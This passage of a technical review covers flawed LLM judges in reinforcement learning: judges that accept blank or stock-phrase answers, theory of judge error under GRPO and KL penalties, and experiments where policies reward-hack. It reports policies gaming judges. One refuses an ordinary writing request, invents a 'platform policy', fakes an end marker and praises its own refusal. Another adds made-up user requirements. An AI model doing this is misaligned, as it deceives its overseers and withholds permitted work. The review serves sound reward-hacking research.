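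In another test, Kim and colleagues replaced names in the reference with other names. They report that no metric reliably detected the change and that chrF scored the translation higher against the altered reference in 98% of cases, by 43 points on average. Changing names can't by itself add 43 points of character overlap, and the gain was largest where the fewest names had changed. The altered references may have been much closer in wording to the translations than the original references were. XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL had lower failure rates, 27% and 23%, but the same problem could have affected those figures.

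Copied source text had one of the largest effects on both metrics. This suggests that comparing a translation with a clean reference would usually penalise a policy for leaving part of a sentence untranslated. The protection fails if the reference contains the same untranslated words, and Kim and colleagues found this kind of error in seven of the nine WMT reference sets they examined. Copying is harder to judge in summaries because a copied sentence is fluent, accurate and in the right language.

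The metrics, particularly MetricX, barely reacted to a reference in the wrong language. Multilingual models represent sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, which helps them compare a translation with its source but makes the language of the translation harder to detect. Prompted judges made a similar mistake when they gave high marks to Standard Arabic in place of Egyptian Arabic.

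### Answers with no content

Some judges accept outputs that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a policy they were training with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge began to write almost nothing and still received high rewards. They then tested ten such outputs on 11 judges. Some outputs were blank or a single punctuation mark, and the others were stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The questions came from five collections, three in mathematics and two covering many subjects, each with 933 to 6,000 questions. Every judge received the question and the correct reference answer, and only had to decide whether the output matched.

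| Judge | Average false-positive rate, % | Highest for any output and collection, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| 7B judge trained by Su and colleagues | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Larger judges did not always have lower false-positive rates. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was low for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, high at 1.5 and 3 billion, low again at 7 and 14 billion, and high at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model was a poor judge in general and seems to have rejected anything that looked different from the reference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models sometimes solve the problem themselves, match their own solution to the reference, and answer "yes" without checking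 the output, but they did not test this directly. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably lower the rate and sometimes raised it.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted about two-thirds of the contentless answers, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this problem. On 2,500 normal answers, it gave the same verdict as GPT-4o 95% of the time. Contentless answers are rare in a normal sample, so a judge's mistakes on them have almost no effect on its accuracy.

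Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy, a judge called Master-RM. They took the 160,000 examples that Su and colleagues had used to train their 7B judge and added 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence, which typically restates the problem or announces a method. They labelled all the added solutions as wrong and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. Master-RM rejected nearly all the contentless outputs, including punctuation marks, which were not among the added examples. It also agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of normal answers, so its resistance did not come simply from rejecting more answers of every kind.

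The added examples account for only part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B had an average false-positive rate of 12.6% before any such training, 1.1% after training on the data from Su and colleagues alone, and 0.1% with the added examples, which helped mostly in the worst cases. The test also covers a narrow kind of failure, since it contains no long, fluent answers with a serious mistake. GPT-4o, the standard for normal answers, also accepts some answers that have no content.

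A list of banned phrases would be a weaker defence than retraining. When Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of text for phrases similar to those they had tested, GPT-4o accepted the new phrases too, in one case on half of the questions in a dataset. A filter would have to check whether the output contains an answer.

Newer or more specialised judges can be much harder to fool. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer to 471 mathematics problems. They took 13 of these kinds from earlier work by Huang and colleagues on rule-based and model-based verifiers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter judge trained to check answers, accepted no kind on more than 0.4% of the problems. A rule that compares final answers would also reject a blank,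 but strict rules reject some good answers too.

All of these tests used questions with short, definite answers. A judge that grades a summary for coverage has to look for particular details, so it may be less likely to pass an empty one. In either case, a minimum length would stop outputs that are blank or contain only punctuation before they reached the judge. The published filters in *Translate-R1* set a maximum length but no minimum, so they would let these outputs through to the judge.

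A test on fixed outputs can show that a judge has a flaw, but not that a policy will exploit it. In these tests the researcher supplies the bad outputs, whereas in training the policy must write one by chance before the judge can reward it. Lyu and colleagues describe a case from Huang and colleagues in which a small judge accepted many contentless answers in fixed tests, but the policy trained against it never exploited this flaw. The policy did learn to exploit a second judge, which had been fine-tuned from the first to be more accurate. The choice of test strings may help explain this result. When Lyu and colleagues tested specific strings, the more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems and the original judge on only 13%, and a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for similar strings. A policy that writes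 millions of outputs may also find a flaw that no researcher thought to test.

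## What theory predicts when the judge makes mistakes

A mathematical model of training can estimate how much damage a given kind of judging error should do, but it can't identify a judge's flaws. The estimate depends mainly on whether the error is random or systematic.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the output is truly good. A systematic error depends on some other property, such as the output's length, language or opening words. The policy can learn to produce or avoid outputs with that property, so the judge's error rate can change during training. Most judges make both kinds of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias that depends on the output, and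 noise.

### Random errors

Suppose that every output is either good (quality q = 1) or bad (q = 0), and that the judge gives a 1 if it accepts the output and a 0 if it doesn't. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of good outputs the judge accepts, and FPR is the false-positive rate. A good output then scores TPR on average and a bad one scores FPR. One formula covers both cases:

$$E[\text{score} \mid q] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,q$$

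GRPO subtracts the group's average score. If a share q̄ of the group is good, the expected average is FPR + (TPR − FPR)q̄, and subtracting it leaves

$$E[\text{score} - \text{group average}] = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(q - \bar{q})$$

With a perfect judge, the result would be q − q̄. Random errors therefore shrink the expected learning signal by a factor of TPR − FPR but keep its direction, as long as TPR is higher than FPR. A judge that accepts 90% of good summaries (TPR) and 20% of bad ones (FPR) keeps 70% of the signal. In a group of four good and four bad summaries, the good ones score 0.35 above the average instead of 0.5, and the bad ones score 0.35 below it.

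Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) built a theory of GRPO around it in *Rate or Fate?*. The theory predicts that the policy improves if J is positive, stops learning if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipping the results of the unit tests. The table gives averages over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

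| TPR | FPR | J | Problems solved after training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The results follow the predicted order, but at a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which J alone can't explain.

The formula assumes that every output is either good or bad, and that within a group the judge has one error rate for all good outputs and another for all bad ones. These rates may differ between prompts, but then each prompt has its own J. A judge with an average J of 0.7 could have a negative J for translations into Egyptian Arabic, where the models in the Apple study gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety of Arabic. Training would then make the policy worse at those translations while improving it at others.

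The judge's error rates may also change as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a case in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If that judge accepted 90% of good outputs in both cases, its J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

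Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, σ. In a large group, the average advantage of good outputs is then J/σ higher than that of bad ones. For pass-or-fail scores, σ is √(a(1 − a)), where a is the share of outputs the judge accepts. The table shows this gap for a perfect judge and for one with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2.

| Good outputs | Accepted by the imperfect judge | Gap, perfect judge | Gap, imperfect judge | Signal kept |
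|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |
| 20% | 34% | 2.50 | 1.48 | 59% |
| 50% | 55% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 80% | 76% | 2.50 | 1.64 | 66% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |

The imperfect judge keeps 70% of the signal when half of the outputs are good, but much less when nearly all are good or nearly all are bad. With a perfect judge, the division enlarges advantages most in those lopsided groups. Errors make the scores in them vary more, so the division enlarges advantages less.

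This may explain why false positives did more harm in the Python experiment. The policy solved few problems, so most of its outputs were bad, and false positives added more variation than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues' theory implies that false negatives do more harm late in training, when most outputs are good. Without false negatives, the share of bad outputs falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With false negatives, it falls only in proportion to 1/t.

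Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a judge's random mistakes into large advantages. If all eight summaries of an article are bad, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.2 accepts at least one of them 83% of the time. If it accepts only one, that summary gets an advantage of 2.65. These mistakes cancel out over many articles, but they make each update less reliable.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes a similar argument about graded scores. For a policy trained on open-ended tasks with a reward model, leaving out the division raised the win rate in creative writing, as judged by GPT-4o, from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference in mathematics, where a rule scored the answers exactly.

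### Accurate scores that hardly differ

Even a judge that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can be a poor source of reward if its scores differ too little. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount. The bound depends on reward variance, which measures how widely a judge's scores spread over the outputs the policy is likely to write for one prompt. The bound is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a judge with a thousandth of the variance has a bound ten times as long.

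Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using another reward model to measure true quality. One judge ranked all outputs correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Five others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, but their scores were more spread out, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. True quality rose faster with the less accurate judges. Razin and colleagues warn that this advantage may not last, because in longer training with an inaccurate judge, true quality levels off sooner and may fall.

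The training algorithm in this experiment didn't divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. If a judge only compressed its scores, that division would restore the size of the advantages. But it can't separate outputs that tie, and it enlarges noise along with real differences. GRPO therefore depends on how large the true differences are compared with the noise.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this comparison, assuming the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. Suppose an output's true quality is one standard deviation above the average of its group of eight. If the judge's noise is as large as the true spread in quality, the output gets a positive advantage about 86% of the time. If the noise is twice as large, this falls to about 70%.

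### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that random errors only slow learning as long as J is positive. With a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same result. But this prediction doesn't hold when training includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy.

The penalty is usually a weight, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy π that does best on reward minus penalty has a simple form. Let R(y) be the reward for output y, and π₀(y) the probability that the starting policy gives to it. Setting the derivative for each output to zero, with a constant λ to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

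$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and therefore

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes this short proof, but the result is much older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so training pushes the policy harder towards high scores.

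Random errors multiply the differences in expected reward by J, which has the same effect as raising β to β/J. Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs are good initially and β is 0.5. With a perfect judge, 65% of the best policy's outputs would be good. With a J of 0.7, 50% would be, and longer training wouldn't close the gap. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that random errors also lower the final success rate when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

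### Errors the policy can aim for

J can be a poor guide when the judge's errors are systematic. A judge that overrates one rare kind of output will have a low false-positive rate at first, because few outputs are of that kind. The rate rises as the policy learns to write more of them.

A constructed example, with invented numbers, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a judge gives honest summaries an average score of 0.6. It gives 0.9 to near-copies, which repeat a sentence from the article with a word or two changed. At the start, 1% of the policy's summaries are near-copies. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every honest summary scores exactly 0.6. According to the formula, training multiplies the ratio of near-copies to honest summaries by e^(0.3/β):

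$$\frac{\text{near-copies}}{\text{honest summaries}} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times e^{(0.9 - 0.6)/\beta}$$

At a β of 0.1, the multiplier is about 20 and near-copies make up 17% of the best policy's summaries. Halving β squares the multiplier, so lowering β to 0.05 raises the multiplier to about 403 and the share of near-copies to 80%.

If careful readers would give a near-copy only 0.3, and the judge scores other summaries correctly, then at a β of 0.05 average true quality falls from about 0.60 to 0.36 while the judge's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.84. Experiments with an independent grader have also measured quality falling as the judge's score rises.

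Systematic false negatives usually do less harm. If a judge wrongly rejects good summaries that begin with a date, the policy can learn to begin them differently. But if the judge rejects every summary in one language, the policy gets no useful signal for that language.

### Adding a filter

Suppose a filter catches 80% of the near-copies and scores them 0, while the other 20% evade it and still score 0.9. Those that evade it make up 0.2% of summaries before training, but 4% after training with a β of 0.1 and 45% with a β of 0.05. The table also includes two stricter filters.

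| Near-copies the filter catches | Near-copies after training, β = 0.1 | Near-copies after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 80% |
| 80% | 4% | 45% |
| 95% | 1% | 17% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 4% |

A filter that catches 80% of near-copies divides their ratio to honest summaries by five, whatever the penalty strength β. Lowering β from 0.05 to about 0.039 multiplies the ratio by five and cancels the filter's benefit. To keep near-copies below 5% of summaries, the filter would have to catch about three-quarters of them at a β of 0.1 and nearly 99% at 0.05, so catching 80% is enough at the higher value but not at the lower one. As β approaches zero, near-copies approach 100% of summaries unless the filter catches every one.

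A filter's benefit therefore depends on how rarely the policy produces bad outputs that get past it and on how strongly training optimizes the policy. The share of known bad outputs the filter catches is not enough to predict the result. An exact-match rule like the one in *Translate-R1* could catch nearly all the copying at the start of training and still fail to stop near-copies later.

### Limits of the example

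The formula describes the end point of training, which a real run may never reach. With eight summaries per article, only 7.7% of groups would contain a near-copy at the start, and 1.6% would contain one that evades the filter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that wrong rewards have little effect within a limited training time if the outputs that receive them are rare enough at the start. A filter can therefore help by delaying the problem until after training ends. Later experiments with planted flaws test how well the starting frequency predicts exploitation.

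Shang and colleagues also showed that some errors help. A policy can get stuck on common but mediocre outputs, and scoring those outputs too low can help it move to better ones faster. A strict filter that rejects some passable summaries may therefore do less harm than its error rate suggests.

The assumption that every honest summary scores 0.6 overstates the success of near-copies, because if the scores varied, the best honest summaries would gain probability too. If honest scores followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then without a filter near-copies would reach about 11% instead of 17% at a β of 0.1, and about 36% instead of 80% at a β of 0.05.

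The values of β also don't carry over directly to GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the 0.3 difference in scores. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors in group-relative training the field's largest gap. Real networks may not reach the formula's optimum either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that at a small β, networks tend to settle on a few high-scoring outputs instead of spreading probability as the formula requires.

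Finally, the formula treats each output separately, but a network that learns to copy from one article will probably copy from others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions with a grader that accepted wrong answers according to a fixed but arbitrary rule. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers on training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

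This kind of generalisation could make a filter more or less effective than the formula predicts. For example, penalising exact copies might discourage all copying, or it might teach the policy to change a word in each sentence it copies.

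## Training experiments scored by an independent grader

The example of near-copied summaries implies that a judge's score can keep rising while true quality falls. To test this on a real policy, researchers have to measure quality many times during training. Human evaluation is too slow and expensive for that, so they use a second model, the grader. The judge supplies the reward, and the grader scores the policy's outputs at regular intervals without influencing training. If both scores rise, the policy has probably improved, but if the judge's score rises while the grader's falls, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

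The size of the gap between the two scores means little, because one grader may be stricter. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that a constant bias would move a grader's whole curve up or down, but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the test can't rule out a grader whose errors change with the policy's writing.

### The rise and fall of quality

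The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the grader and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers had the grader label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as judges. When they trained policies against these judges, the grader's score rose at first and later fell, while the judge's score kept rising.

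Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting score set to zero, the grader's score during reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. Larger judges had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and puts it further from the start. The derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

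$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The score returns to zero when log d equals α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n outputs and the judge picks one, with no training. The formula for best-of-n is d(α − βd), which peaks at α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point from the judge then corresponds, on average, to an extra

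$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, this is half a point, and it is never negative. The researchers mainly blame the fall on outputs that no longer resemble those the judge learned from. For example, a judge may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are long enough.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't help much. It stopped the policy closer to its starting point, but the grader's score at any given distance was no better.

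Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak grader score depends on the judge's training data. They trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Under this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak by about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. They tested this by selecting or reweighting outputs from a fixed model, so the formula still needs testing in policy training.

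### Weak and strong judges with a rubric

The same curve appears with prompted judges that check outputs against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and relatively weak, and GPT-OSS-120B. The grader was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated how many all three panel members rejected.

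| Judge and subject | Wrongly credited before training, % of all criteria | New credits rejected by the panel, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

The two columns have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't reveal exactly how much training increased the error rate. But the rising figures for GPT-4o-mini mean that the panel gave no credit for a growing share of what the policy learned. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

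The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In a third of the cases, the judge accepted an output with only one of the two things a criterion required.

A more capable judge doesn't always produce a better policy. In *QUBRIC* (2026), judges with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and a leading commercial model all produced policies of similar quality. The smallest judge may already have been good enough to apply the rubric reliably.

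Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader. In their medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then, every science answer was hitting the length limit. A length penalty might have prevented this, but only if it had started before all the outputs in a group were equally long.

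*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step and scores every output in a group on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. With about half of the criteria left out, the grader's average score between steps 400 and 600 rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, relative to training with the full rubric. The science score still fell by 16 points from its peak, so the method reduced reward hacking but didn't stop it.

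### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Yale tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. Like Gao and colleagues, they used one model both to train the judges and to grade the policies, in this case GPT-OSS-120B.

1. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 outputs from 0 to 9.
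2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on these scores. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as well as its scores, and then had a round of reinforcement learning.
3. Each judge supplied the reward for three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, in up to 1,200 steps of GRPO on general user requests.
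4. GPT-OSS-120B graded the policies' outputs for 1,000 other requests.

All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking. Most of them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their judge, while the scores given by GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. With larger judges, these scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

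With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judged by these scores alone, training with reasoning judges looks like a clear success.

The outputs show otherwise. One request asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The Llama policy, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, added a comment that the refusal was correct and well explained, and made up a policy that banned this kind of request. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented policy as real and gave the output a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found the same strategy in all of them.

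The judge's prompt already included an instruction to check whether an output was written to obtain a high score and, if so, to treat it as very poor. The prompt also marked where the output began and ended. The researchers had added these protections because policies in their early tests wrote such outputs. They then tried several further changes to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt, including rules against this particular strategy, but the model still failed to detect it.

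The strategy also fooled a different model, GPT-4.1, which grades the widely used Arena-Hard test by comparing a model's outputs with those of a fixed rival. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing against Gemini 2.0 Flash, higher than Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%. On the harder technical requests it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared outputs in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard requests. It added made-up requirements to the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

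In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once policies could manipulate a judge, which they thought the models of the time were too weak to do. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, found such a strategy through trial and error. The other two policies did less well on Arena-Hard, possibly because they started from different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B are both from 2025, and newer graders may be harder to fool in this way.

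### Agreement on fixed outputs and results in training

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 fixed examples. The table shows this agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and the result of training with each judge.

| Judge | Alpha | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B | 0.90 | Reward hacking |
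| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 0.85 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 0.86 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 0.80 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 0.86 | Higher grader scores than with short reasoning |
| 4B, long reasoning, with imitation | 0.86 | High grader scores |
| 8B, long reasoning, with imitation (982 tokens) | 0.89 | High grader scores |

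The judge with the highest alpha led to reward hacking, while the 4B judge with an alpha of 0.86 produced policies that the grader scored highly. Two 4B reasoning judges had almost the same alpha but opposite results, and they differed only in whether they had learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential for training a good judge. But imitation could also have passed on GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses. If so, any trick that fooled the judge would probably fool the grader too, and the grader's scores would rise for the wrong reason. The refusals fit this explanation well. The experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from better judging, because neither people nor an unrelated model scored the policies throughout training.

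The fixed examples also contained ordinary outputs from other language models. After 1,000 training steps, a policy writes text that none of those models would have written, so agreement on the examples is weak evidence of how the judge will score that text.

The size of the reasoning judge still mattered. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached higher scores from the grader than those trained with the non-reasoning version. Their scores then fell, though by less. An untrained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced little improvement. Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Serving the judge and training the policy each took 32 processors, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

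### Ratings, true-or-false verdicts and ties

A judge's output format can affect training even when its accuracy doesn't improve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared judges that marked each rubric criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and science questions, with Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B was the grader. With two tests for each subject, this gave 16 comparisons.

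Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the formats were equally good and the comparisons independent, ratings would still win at least 10 about 23% of the time. To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the combined verdicts of three larger models.

| Judge | Comparisons in which ratings gave the better policy | Accuracy with ratings |
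|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 8 | Higher in 3 of 4 settings |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 | Lower in all 4 settings |

Using ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts helped most with the judge that ratings made less accurate. However, the accuracy figures aren't fully comparable, because a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating of 7 counts as 90% correct if the larger models averaged 8.

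Zhang and colleagues argue that ratings work better because they produce fewer ties. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only six different rewards, so outputs of different quality often get the same one. In their example, six of a group's eight outputs get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs of outputs (53.6%) are tied. GRPO gives each of the six tied outputs an advantage of 0.47, and gives the other two −0.28 and −2.56 respectively. The policy learns to avoid the worst output, but it can't learn from these rewards which of the six is best.

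When judges gave true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs were tied early in training, depending on the policy, judge and subject. All eight outputs tied in only 3% to 8% of groups. Using ratings instead reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings.

Asking the judge to check all the criteria in one call can create many more ties. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, this raised the share of tied pairs in science from 26% to 64%, and in a third of groups every response tied. The policy's scores fell from 0.558 to 0.547 on one science test and from 0.516 to 0.494 on the other.

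Ties don't always make the policy worse. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts without an explanation, 69% of the pairs in one medical setting were tied and 39% of groups gave the policy no training signal. That policy scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 for a policy whose judge produced half as many ties. Ties waste computation, but the remaining groups may still contain enough information to train the policy.

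The number of ties also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can separate one policy's outputs well and give nearly equal scores to another's, so researchers have to measure ties on outputs from the policy they want to train. *RAR^2* (2026) discards criteria that have unstable verdicts or don't distinguish between outputs. It beat the next-best method by the most when the judge reasoned least, by 6.7% on HealthBench and 12.2% on PRBench, a test of professional reasoning.

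### A critique before or after the verdict

Zhang and colleagues also compared judges that wrote a short critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Writing the critique after the verdict produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

This could explain why a critique placed first did worse, but not why a critique placed after the verdict did better than none. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique can't affect a verdict that comes before it. Any real difference must come from the instructions, perhaps because a judge that has to justify its verdict gives a different one. Some of the difference may be noise. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, putting the verdict first beat putting the critique first in three of four tests, but it lost the fourth 0.498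 to 0.533, which was by far the largest gap.

The judges in this study wrote only a brief critique, with no training, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with the advantage of reasoning judges in the Meta and Yale study. Those judges reasoned at length and had learned to do so from a stronger model. Liu and colleagues also had poor results with short reasoning.

### When the grader is wrong

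The main weakness of these experiments is that the grader is itself a language model. If the model being trained learns to fool both the judge and the grader, it will appear to have improved. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, the model that accepted the invented policies, as their grader. One of their two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same family and may share its weaknesses. Ratings did best with this judge, so part of their advantage could come from outputs that both models overrate.

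A grader from a different family reduces this risk, and a panel reduces it further, but GPT-4.1 still accepted tricks that the Llama policies had learned in training with Qwen3 judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their panel members with human graders and found F1 scores of 79% to 81%, about the level of agreement between human graders on similar tests.

Even a good grader can give a misleading answer if researchers ask it the wrong question. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original Qwen2.5-7B with the medical policy trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy was 1.07 points better for completeness, but 0.85 points worse for factual correctness and 2.91 worse for conciseness.

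The rubrics probably contributed to this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A summary reward based only on coverage would have the same imbalance. *Translate-R1* partly corrects for this imbalance with a gate for invented facts and a length penalty.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained policies specifically on summarisation or translation. The refusals would probably not earn high scores in those tasks if the judge had a reference answer, since a refusal has nothing in common with a reference translation. A policy could more easily raise its score by adding a sentence that praises its own translation. *Translate-R1* has no filter for text addressed to the judge.

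## Training experiments with flaws planted or measured in advance

Researchers usually find a flaw in an ordinary judge only after a policy has exploited it. They then can't easily tell when the policy began exploiting the flaw, or why it exploited that one rather than another. Three studies from 2026 make these questions easier to answer because the researchers planted the flaw or measured it in advance.

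### A bias added to a clean judge
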